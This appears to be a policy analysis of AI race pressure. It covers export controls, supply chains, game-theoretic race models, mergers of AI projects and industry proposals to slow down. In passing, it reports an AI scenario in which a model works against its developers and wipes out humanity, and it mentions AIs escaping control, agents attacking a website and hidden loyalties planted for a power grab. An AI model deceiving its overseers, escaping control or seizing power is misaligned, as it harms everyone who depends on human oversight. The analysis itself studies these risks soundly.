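Export controls deprive Chinese developers of chips in the short run, but over a longer period they give Chinese manufacturers a protected market and a reason to replace American suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Huawei expects $12bn in revenue from AI chips this year. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading, and ByteDance signed a $7bn supply agreement with the company. As more Chinese developers use Huawei's chips, they find faults in its software that Huawei can fix.

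The date of transformative AI determines which effect matters more. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, most of the new Chinese factories will come too late. Huawei's output in 2028 is projected to be roughly a hundredth of Nvidia's. A Chinese developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be about 18 to 28 months behind if methods kept improving at the rate implied by DeepSeek's estimates, compared with the 12 to 18 months that DeepSeek reported. Transformer argues that a temporary advantage in compute could become permanent if it led to self-improving AI.

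If transformative AI arrives in the mid-2030s, export controls could leave the United States facing a competitor that it can no longer cut off from chips. If it arrives around 2030, the outcome is less clear, because China might have enough chips for one or two frontier projects while still producing far fewer than Nvidia. The Chinese government could then determine the number of competitors by how it divided the chips.

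Cunningham objects that export controls may increasingly affect how Chinese companies design models rather than whether they can build them. Meituan's LongCat is evidence for this, because it was designed around chips with little memory. But a company can design around a shortage more easily for one training run than for thousands of automated researchers, which need chips continuously. The case for controls is therefore strongest if AI research is automated soon.

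### Which links industrial policy can reach

A country could try to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. Akimitsu examines how concentrated each link is and, for the minerals, whether industrial policy could change that. The table gives each link's Herfindahl index (10,000 for a single supplier).

| Link | Index | Leading supplier | What industrial policy could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | 9,804 | China, 99 percent | Recover it at existing alumina refineries |
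| Graphite processing | 8,649 | China, 93 percent | Build refineries, since the ore is widespread |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China, 90 percent | Build refineries, but not quickly |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | China, 79 percent | Build refineries, though half the ore reserves are in Congo |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | TSMC, 90 percent | Not assessed |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | About 10,000 | ASML, 100 percent | Not assessed |

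Most of the mineral bottlenecks result from where countries built refineries rather than where the ore is. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but does 93 percent of the processing. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, so they could recover gallium without opening new mines.

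Private firms are reluctant to build these refineries because the dominant producer can cut prices until they fail. Akimitsu suggests that governments guarantee purchases or set a minimum price. For tungsten and rare-earth processing, where substitutes are poor and new capacity takes years to build, he recommends stockpiles.

A higher price for these minerals would hardly matter to AI developers, because raw materials are a tiny part of a chip's cost. If gallium made up 0.1 percent of that cost, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by 0.1 percent. The danger is losing the supply altogether. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, so it has some leverage against chip restrictions.

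Akimitsu doesn't say whether industrial policy could produce a second ASML or TSMC. China's experience suggests that doing so would take many years, even for a large state with a strong motive. A smaller country would do better to buy finished chips, but it would then depend on the governments that control their export.

### Whether transformative AI would lead to more programs

Once AI did most of a country's work, a foreign government that could switch it off would have enormous power over that country. The US government has already shown that a government can do this, by shutting down Anthropic's models for 19 days. Transformative AI would therefore probably increase demand for national AI programs, and the economic growth it brought would help pay for them.

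Automated research would also make these programs easier to staff, but it would save little money, because automated researchers need chips to run on and Liang told investors that salaries were a relatively small share of spending. Automated research would have a larger effect on which states could compete. The table uses the formula for software progress that Tadepalli quotes and assumes that every state has access to equally good automated researchers.

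| State compared with the leader | Progress with human researchers | Progress with automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of chips, a tenth of the researchers | 28 percent of the leader's | Equal to the leader's |
| Same number of researchers, a tenth of the chips | 35 percent of the leader's | 10 percent of the leader's |

Automating AI research would help a state that has few researchers but many chips, as the Gulf states hope to have. It would hurt a state such as Britain or France, whose main strength is its researchers. This assumes that all states have equal access to research models, but the leader could keep its best ones for itself. A Gulf state would then have to run weaker models on its chips.

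Some governments might settle for guaranteed access to an ally's AI, which would be much cheaper than building a competitor. Governments that remembered the 19-day shutdown would find this less appealing.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People have overestimated the spread of a powerful technology before. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

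Several things slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. The United States promised to defend many of its allies, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programs. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and brought inspections. Some countries, such as Sweden, decided that a bomb wasn't worth the cost and danger.

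Like enriched uranium, AI chips are hard to make and few companies can supply them. A promise of access to American AI could also give allies less reason to build their own, just as a promise of military protection can give them less reason to build nuclear weapons. Both similarities suggest that fewer states will reach the frontier than now say they want to.

It is harder for a state to stay at the AI frontier than to remain a nuclear power. A modest nuclear arsenal is enough to deter an attack, and old bombs remain dangerous. A frontier AI developer loses its position within months if it stops improving, so the state has to keep funding it.

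Other differences make AI harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Unlike bombs, AI is useful in almost every business, so governments want it even if they have no enemies. AI chips are easier to smuggle than plutonium because companies sell them openly for ordinary purposes. And a spy who steals a model's weights has a working copy, whereas building a bomb from a stolen design still requires producing the fuel.

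Nuclear weapons also spread slowly enough for latecomers to catch up. The ninth state, North Korea, tested its first bomb 61 years after the United States did. If superintelligence follows transformative AI within two or three years, a state that waits for transformative AI before ordering chips and power plants will probably be too late. New competitors would then have to come from programs that already had large clusters, and outside the United States only China is close to having developers that could use such clusters to build frontier models.

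## How the number and spacing of competitors affect race pressure

New state programs and mergers change how many developers are in the race. That number affects race pressure, which is what each developer expects to lose to rivals by slowing down for safety. Race pressure also depends on how far apart the developers are and what the winner gets.

### A formula for race pressure

Suppose the leading developer could spend two more months testing a model before release. Its race pressure is

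race pressure = Δp × (W − L)

where Δp is how much the delay raises the chance that a rival overtakes it, W is what winning is worth to it, and L is what losing is worth. The number and spacing of rivals determine Δp, and W − L measures the stakes.

If each of m rivals independently has a chance q of overtaking the leader during the delay, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^m. The table assumes that the leader would certainly have won without the delay, and that winning is worth $100bn more than losing.

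| Rivals | Chance that each overtakes | Chance that at least one does | Race pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 close | 30% | 30% | $30bn |
| 4 close | 30% | 76% | $76bn |
| 1 distant | 2% | 2% | $2bn |
| 4 distant | 2% | 8% | $8bn |
| 10 distant | 2% | 18% | $18bn |

One close rival puts more pressure on the leader than ten distant ones. Each extra rival adds less pressure than the one before. The added pressure is probably even smaller in practice, because developers use similar chips and methods and tend to succeed or fail together.

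The leader has to weigh this pressure against the benefit of testing. If testing would cut the chance of a disaster by five percentage points, and a disaster would cost the company $200bn, testing is worth $10bn to the company. It would run the tests if it had four distant rivals, but not if it had ten distant rivals or one close rival.

A developer that isn't ahead has less to lose from a delay when it has more competitors. If five equal developers each have a one-in-five chance of winning, a delay can reduce any one developer's chance by at most 20 percentage points. With two equal developers, it can reduce that chance by up to 50 points. A crowded race can therefore put less pressure on each developer, even though more developers are under pressure.

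Doubling the stakes doubles race pressure, and the stakes could be very high if losing means living under a rival's domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The United States and China are both accelerating, even though standard investment theory predicts that people will wait when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this as a game of preemption, in which each side moves early to stop the other from getting there first.

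### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the trade-off between speed and safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, because giving up safety can raise a team's c − s by at most 1.

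Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium), and the result depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to its risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

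s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less safety because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from having made its own AI unsafe.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk, for the same reason.

If everyone's capability is public, only the best team's lead over the second, Δ, matters. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to overtake it, s = Δ/e (at most 1). For example, if Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. The second team could win only by reducing its own safety to 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5).

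The table gives the chance of disaster according to these formulas, with enmity at its maximum of 1.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams never reduces the risk when teams have no information or full information. With private information, adding teams does reduce the risk if skill matters enough. When μ, which measures how much skill matters, is 10, five teams are less dangerous than two because only weak teams cut safety and the best of five is rarely weak.

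Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With public information and μ at 1, halving the enmity among five teams cuts the risk from 83 to 67 percent, as much as removing three of the teams would.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other conditions. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, two teams run a 56 percent risk if each knows only its own capability and a 42 percent risk if each knows both.

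In the public case, the best team's average lead shrinks as teams are added. With n teams the lead is μ/(n + 1), so when μ is 1 it is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra teams raise the risk only by making it more likely that one is close behind the leader. A newcomer that ranked third or lower wouldn't change the risk.

The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others afterwards, and giving up a point of safety helps a team exactly as much as gaining a point of skill. But the role of the leader's margin doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

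### Effort per competitor and in total

Rivals can also compete by spending more. In the standard economic model of this, named after Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning a prize equals its share of everyone's spending. If n equal rivals each spend x on a prize worth V, an extra dollar raises a rival's chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x). Each keeps spending until the last dollar earns back only a dollar, so

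x = V × (n − 1)/n²

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% |

As more rivals compete, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize.

*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* uses a more general version, which raises each rival's spending to a power R before comparing it with the others'. A higher R makes the biggest spender more likely to win and increases each rival's predicted spending in proportion. With R at 1.5, two rivals each spend 37.5 percent of the prize's value, or 75 percent together. Real people may spend even more, as *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which players spent more than the theory predicted.

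Whether effort per developer or total effort matters more for safety depends on whose AI can cause harm. Suppose a developer's risk of causing a disaster rises by one percentage point for every 10 percent of the prize it spends on racing. With two developers, each has a 2.5 percent risk, and with five, each has a 1.6 percent risk. If only the winner's AI is dangerous, five developers are safer than two. But if any developer's AI could cause a disaster, the overall risk is 4.9 percent with two developers and 7.7 percent with five. An AI could escape its developer's control, or help someone make a pathogen, before its developer had won anything. Total effort is therefore usually the better guide to overall risk, while effort per developer indicates how careful any one company is likely to be.

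A richer developer can pay for more testing as well as more training, so spending isn't dangerous in itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect the result to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a disaster would harm a firm even if it stayed out, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make development safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but makes it more dangerous when there are more.

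### Close rivals and distant followers

The Tullock formula assumes that rivals are equal and choose their spending once. In a longer race, firms can see who is ahead and respond. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny head start can sometimes end a race.

Suppose two firms want a patent worth $1bn. The leader needs ten months of work and the follower eleven, and each month costs $60m. If both work at full speed, the follower will have spent $600m when the leader wins. If the follower knows that the leader can always match its pace, it will give up before spending anything, and the leader can then slow down. The follower has a reason to compete only if it could overtake the leader, for instance through a lucky discovery.

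Christopher Harris and John Vickers added uncertainty to such a race in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows, so pressure is highest when they are level.

Some evidence for this comes from ordinary industries. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues found that British firms' patenting peaked at a middling level of competition. They attributed the rise up to that point to level firms trying to get ahead of each other, and the fall beyond it to laggards having too little to gain from catching up. In a laboratory experiment, *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues found that more competition increased research spending by firms that were level and reduced it among firms that were behind.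 Both studies measure innovation rather than safety, so they don't show which firms cut corners.

AI developers have often overtaken each other, so a lead of a few weeks doesn't discourage a strong rival, though a lead of several years might.

Followers that can't afford to spend more could still take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

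The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, a rival's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round by about 80 percent. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

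This seems to contradict the patent-race models, in which distant followers give up. But the players in the experiment couldn't leave the race, and taking risks earned them money immediately. Because buying more chips costs a lot and skipping a test saves money, a follower might stop trying to match the leader's spending and still become less careful.

### Why fewer competitors can cooperate more easily

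Competitors could also agree to slow down together. Economists use a repeated pricing game to study when such agreements last. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and set prices every month. If they all keep prices high, they share a monthly profit of 1, so each gets 1/n. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one month, but the others then cut prices to cost permanently, and no firm earns a profit again.

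Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. Cooperating is worth

1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = (1/n)/(1 − δ)

while cheating is worth 1. Firms therefore cooperate if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms can cooperate if the discount factor δ, the weight they place on future profits relative to current ones, is at least 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.67 for three firms and 0.8 for five, because each firm gets a smaller share from cooperating as the group grows, while a cheater still takes everything.

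The weight δ also includes the chance that the game continues for another month. If firms discount each later month by 5 percent, and the game has a 25 percent chance of ending each month, δ is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. At that value, two or three firms could still cooperate, but five couldn't.

A decisive final prize undermines cooperation because there is no later round in which to punish cheating. If everyone knows which round is the last, everyone cheats in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so everyone cheats in that one too, and so on back to the start. If a cheater could keep the whole market permanently, cheating would be worth 1/(1 − δ), which is n times as much as cooperating, however patient the firms are. Superintelligence might be such a prize, and Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, called hopes for an international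 safety treaty "fanciful".

There is little evidence so far on how well cooperation would hold in practice. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that these measures work over the long term.

A developer could also slow down alone and hope that others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the commitment is convincing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that their reaction depends on how many there are. In his model, N equal developers compete for a prize Π, and each also has a business worth B, whoever wins. If one of them slows down slightly, the others slow down only if

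Π/B > N(N − 2)

When one developer acts cautiously, the others speed up unless the prize is large enough. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, it has to be worth more than three times each developer's business, and with five, more than 15 times. Caution is therefore more likely to backfire in a larger group.

### Shared harm, unequal caution and hidden rivals

The Tullock contest, the price game and some AI race models leave out accidents that harm every competitor. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, a setback hits only the developer that ignored safety. If an accident would ruin everyone, developers have a reason to slow down even without an agreement.

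Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that face such an accident. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, unrestrained racing isn't stable, and the firms can limit themselves to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome can last, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up earns only about 1.5 percent less than if it kept racing, but that difference is enough to make it race.

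In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms cooperating because their profits continue indefinitely unless there is a disaster. The model has no final prize, so it predicts more cooperation than one would expect from the last round of the price game.

In Gan's model, developers compete for a prize and share a risk of catastrophe. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe ruins all of them, but each developer counts only its own loss. The table shows the model's results for the period between the automation of AI engineering and the arrival of AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field.

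| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the 75 percent risk in the row for three racing developers, basing it mostly on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose the value of a head start to fit that figure. The other rows show how the risk changes from that starting point. If the assumed risk were 25 percent, the common limit would reduce it to about 4 percent.

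Gan also assumes that adding a developer increases the risk only if it makes the others race harder. If every new developer brings its own risk, each developer may do less research as the group grows, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one developer to five.

Closely matched developers face race pressure only if one of them can pull ahead. If every developer in Gan's model published its discoveries immediately, none could gain a lead, and they would all slow down as much as they would under the common limit. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, so some of the race pressure remains.

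These models also treat developers as equally cautious. If one developer in five is instead reckless, a random group of two has a 36 percent chance of including at least one reckless developer, and a group of five has a 67 percent chance. A smaller group is therefore safer on average, but a merger that removes a careful developer could make the group more dangerous.

Developers may not know who their rivals are or how far along they are. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm that can hide its newest models for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, cooperation then lasts only if the time models stay hidden is short enough.

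A rival can also create pressure without being close. During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project, although Germany had scaled back its own programme in 1942. American investigators didn't establish that Germany was far from a bomb until late 1944.

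## Race pressure at the superintelligence stage with fewer or more competitors

To see how consolidation or diffusion would affect race pressure, suppose four companies are close together when transformative AI arrives, with the leader two months ahead of two rivals and four months ahead of the third. The field could change in several ways by the time someone is about to build superintelligence.

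One developer could be far ahead, but only if it automated research first and kept its methods and best models private while its rivals lacked the chips or automated researchers to follow.

Two near-equal blocs could remain if the United States and China each merged their developers. China would also need to get far more chips than it has now or keep stealing American models.

There could be a few leaders and many distant followers, much as in late 2026. Training costs keep the leading group small, while distillation and older open models keep a larger group within about a year of the leaders.

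Finally, many developers could be nearly equal. This would require new methods to leak almost at once, chips to be plentiful, and companies to publish the weights of models good enough to do AI research.

### Race pressure in each case

For a rough comparison, suppose that every two months of lag halves a developer's chance of reaching superintelligence first, relative to the leader's. If the leader at the baseline has a weight of 1, its rivals have weights of ½, ½ and ¼, so its chance of winning is 1 ÷ 2.25, or 44 percent. If it paused for two months, its weight would fall to ½ and its chance to 0.5 ÷ 1.75, or 29 percent. With $100bn at stake, its race pressure is the expected cost of that pause, about $16bn.

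The table repeats this calculation for each later state, first with the same stakes and then with stakes ten times as high.

| State | Chance of winning | Chance after a two-month pause | Race pressure, $100bn at stake | Race pressure, $1tn at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44% | 29% | $16bn | – |
| One developer a year ahead of its only rival | 98% | 97% | $1.5bn | $15bn |
| Two equal blocs | 50% | 33% | $17bn | $167bn |
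| Three equal leaders, ten followers a year behind | 32% | 19% | $13bn | $129bn |
| Ten equal developers | 10% | 5% | $5bn | $47bn |

With the stakes unchanged, two equal blocs face about as much race pressure as the leader does at the baseline, even though there are fewer competitors. Pressure is lower in the other three cases. The ten distant followers add almost no pressure on the three leaders.

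If winning is worth ten times as much, each bloc is under about ten times the baseline pressure, and even a developer with a year's lead is under nearly as much pressure as the leader was in the baseline case.

A field of ten equal developers is less safe than it looks, because any one of them could cause an accident. But the stakes might rise less there, because a winner barely ahead of nine others may not be able to do much with its victory.

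The halving every two months is an assumption. If a developer's chance halved with each month of lag instead, pressure would still be similar in the two cases, at about $33bn at the baseline and $30bn between two blocs.

### How long a leader can pause

A leader that stops improving its models can wait until the nearest follower catches up:

longest pause = capability gap ÷ follower's pace

Both figures are relative to the pace of progress before AI took over research. A leader that has worked at four times that pace for six months is 22 months ahead of a follower that never sped up, or 16 months ahead of one that sped up four months later.

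| Situation | Capability gap in months | Follower's pace | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before automated research | 4 | 1 | 4 months |
| Only the leader has automated research | 22 | 1 | 22 months |
| The follower automates research as the pause begins | 22 | 4 | 5.5 months |
| The follower automated research four months after the leader | 16 | 4 | 4 months |

In the last case, the leader is four times as far ahead as at baseline, but it can still pause for only four months because the follower closes the gap four times as fast. Those four months might be more useful at that stage, because the leader would have more capable models to study and automated researchers could help with the safety work.

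A leader can also slow down without stopping. The gap then shrinks at the difference between the follower's pace and the leader's. If a leader was 16 months ahead and cut its pace from four months of progress per month to two, while the follower stayed at four, the follower would catch up in 16 ÷ (4 − 2) = 8 months.

The number of followers matters because the fastest one determines how long the leader can wait. If even one of ten followers has automated its research, a 22-month pause shrinks to less than six months. Theft could shorten the pause further, since a follower that stole the leader's newest model would catch up immediately. But a follower that depends on copying would probably stall once it caught up, because the leader wouldn't be releasing anything new to copy.

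### One Western project or several

If a government merged its developers, it might create a lead large enough for a long pause. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against such a merger, mainly because one project would have too much power.

A single project would end racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit could be modest, because regulation could also restrain the companies and competition improves safety in some ways. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

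Merging American developers into one project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American and allied chips would speed up Western development, and a larger lead would give the West more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

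Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, and more money and government help to protect them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks could come sooner and be more serious. If it were very large, spies would also have many employees and buildings to target. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying.

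The argument about power is more one-sided and favors having several projects. With several projects, people at one company have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing at another. Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI. A single project would have no competitors to expose it or push it to sell, and it would work more closely with the government. A small group within it could find it easier to give the AI a hidden loyalty to themselves, then use it to seize permanent control.

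The government could design the project to prevent this, perhaps by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such safeguards would last, because a powerful project could ignore them, whereas a company with rivals has to compete to survive.

People who worry more about losing control of AI could accept all of this and still favor a merger. Forethought puts that risk below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and acknowledges that a higher risk might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. It also thinks governments could probably regulate several companies well enough to limit racing between them, but it grants that good regulation is hard and that it could be wrong about this.

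Forethought suggests other ways to stop one developer from dominating, such as a law requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. In recent years, training compute and software efficiency have each grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold gap in effective compute is roughly ten months of progress. A follower that had such a model and progressed at four times that pace could close the gap in two and a half months. The rule would therefore make domination less likely but also shorten how long the leader could safely pause.

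### Two national projects in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, imagines a race between the United States and China in which consolidation leaves one main project in each country. The fictional company OpenBrain leads in the United States, while China gathers its best researchers and most of its new chips around another fictional company, DeepCent. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027 and is only two months behind by the autumn.

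By then, OpenBrain's AI systems are speeding up its research about fiftyfold. Staff find evidence that the newest one is working against them, and a small committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee continues, partly because China is so close behind, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, and the government transfers most of the other American developers' computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent and helps it stay ahead while it builds safer models.

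AI 2027's two endings are consistent with both sides of Forethought's analysis. Merging American projects gives OpenBrain more room to slow down, but it can still decide not to because it fears China. When progress is fifty times faster, a two-month lead equals 100 months of progress at the old pace, but if China reached the same speed, OpenBrain could pause for only two months before losing its lead.

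The scenario illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how likely it is. The pressure on the committee depends heavily on the two-month lag, which Kokotajlo and colleagues chose. In late November 2026, the best Chinese model was almost nine months behind the record. A Chinese theft or a large increase in chip production could bring the real lag closer to the scenario's.

### How much second place is worth

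Race pressure also depends on what the runner-up gets. If the first developer to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, every other company could lose its business, and rival states could lose their independence. Second place would be worth almost nothing, however close the race had been. Trump has made a similar point, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

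Winning the race would be worth less if advanced AI came from an ecosystem of firms, because no developer can build or sell it alone. A developer needs investors, chipmakers and data centres, which can all make demands in return. Most customers also need other companies to fit AI into their work, and those companies would take some of the profit. A developer with rivals less than a year behind would struggle to charge high prices. The revenue forecast behind *AI 2027* assumes that a company could rent out research agents for $20,000 a month, which is hard to believe if a competitor sells something almost as good.

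Suppose winning is worth $5tn to a company. If the runner-up's business is still worth $4tn, the stakes are $1tn, and a two-month pause would cost each of two equal competitors about $167bn. If the runner-up gets nothing, the stakes are $5tn, and the same pause would cost each about $833bn.

The ecosystem argument is strongest before superintelligence, while developers still need outside money and customers. It weakens if an AI can design its own chips, run factories and plan a military campaign. It also applies better to companies than to states, since a government may fear a rival's AI even when no company could profit much from it. The pressure on companies to race depends on how much they expect to lose. If the people running a leading developer believe that second place is worthless, they will race even if they are wrong.

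### Amodei's plan and his rivals' responses

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also points to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

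Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If the nearest follower worked at four times the old pace, a leader would need a capability gap of 48 to 96 months, measured at the old pace, to take that much time alone. No developer has a lead close to that, so his plan depends on cooperation.

The proposal has three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

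Sam Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the general idea. But Musk said research probably wouldn't slow down, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back capabilities would slow followers that copy released models, but the leaders would still race each other in private.

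An agreement on pace might also violate antitrust law. Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

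The law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies can lawfully test models together and share information about threats, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). But the firm considers a pact to slow innovation close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Having few competitors makes such a pact easier to negotiate but doesn't make it legal.

### Company agreements and legal limits

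Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed proposal on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to legislate. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the main limits he proposes. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Regulators could also ban training or using models above a certain capability level until the developer had adequate safeguards.

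OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safety methods improved. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers calculate perplexity differently, so companies would find it hard to check each other's figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

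A voluntary plan like OpenAI's becomes harder to sustain with each additional company, because each one has to trust all the others. OpenAI says that its pause in September hurt its competitive position and that a company slowing down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. A law applies to every American developer, including any that appear later, so its effectiveness depends less on the number of companies and more on whether regulators can enforce it.

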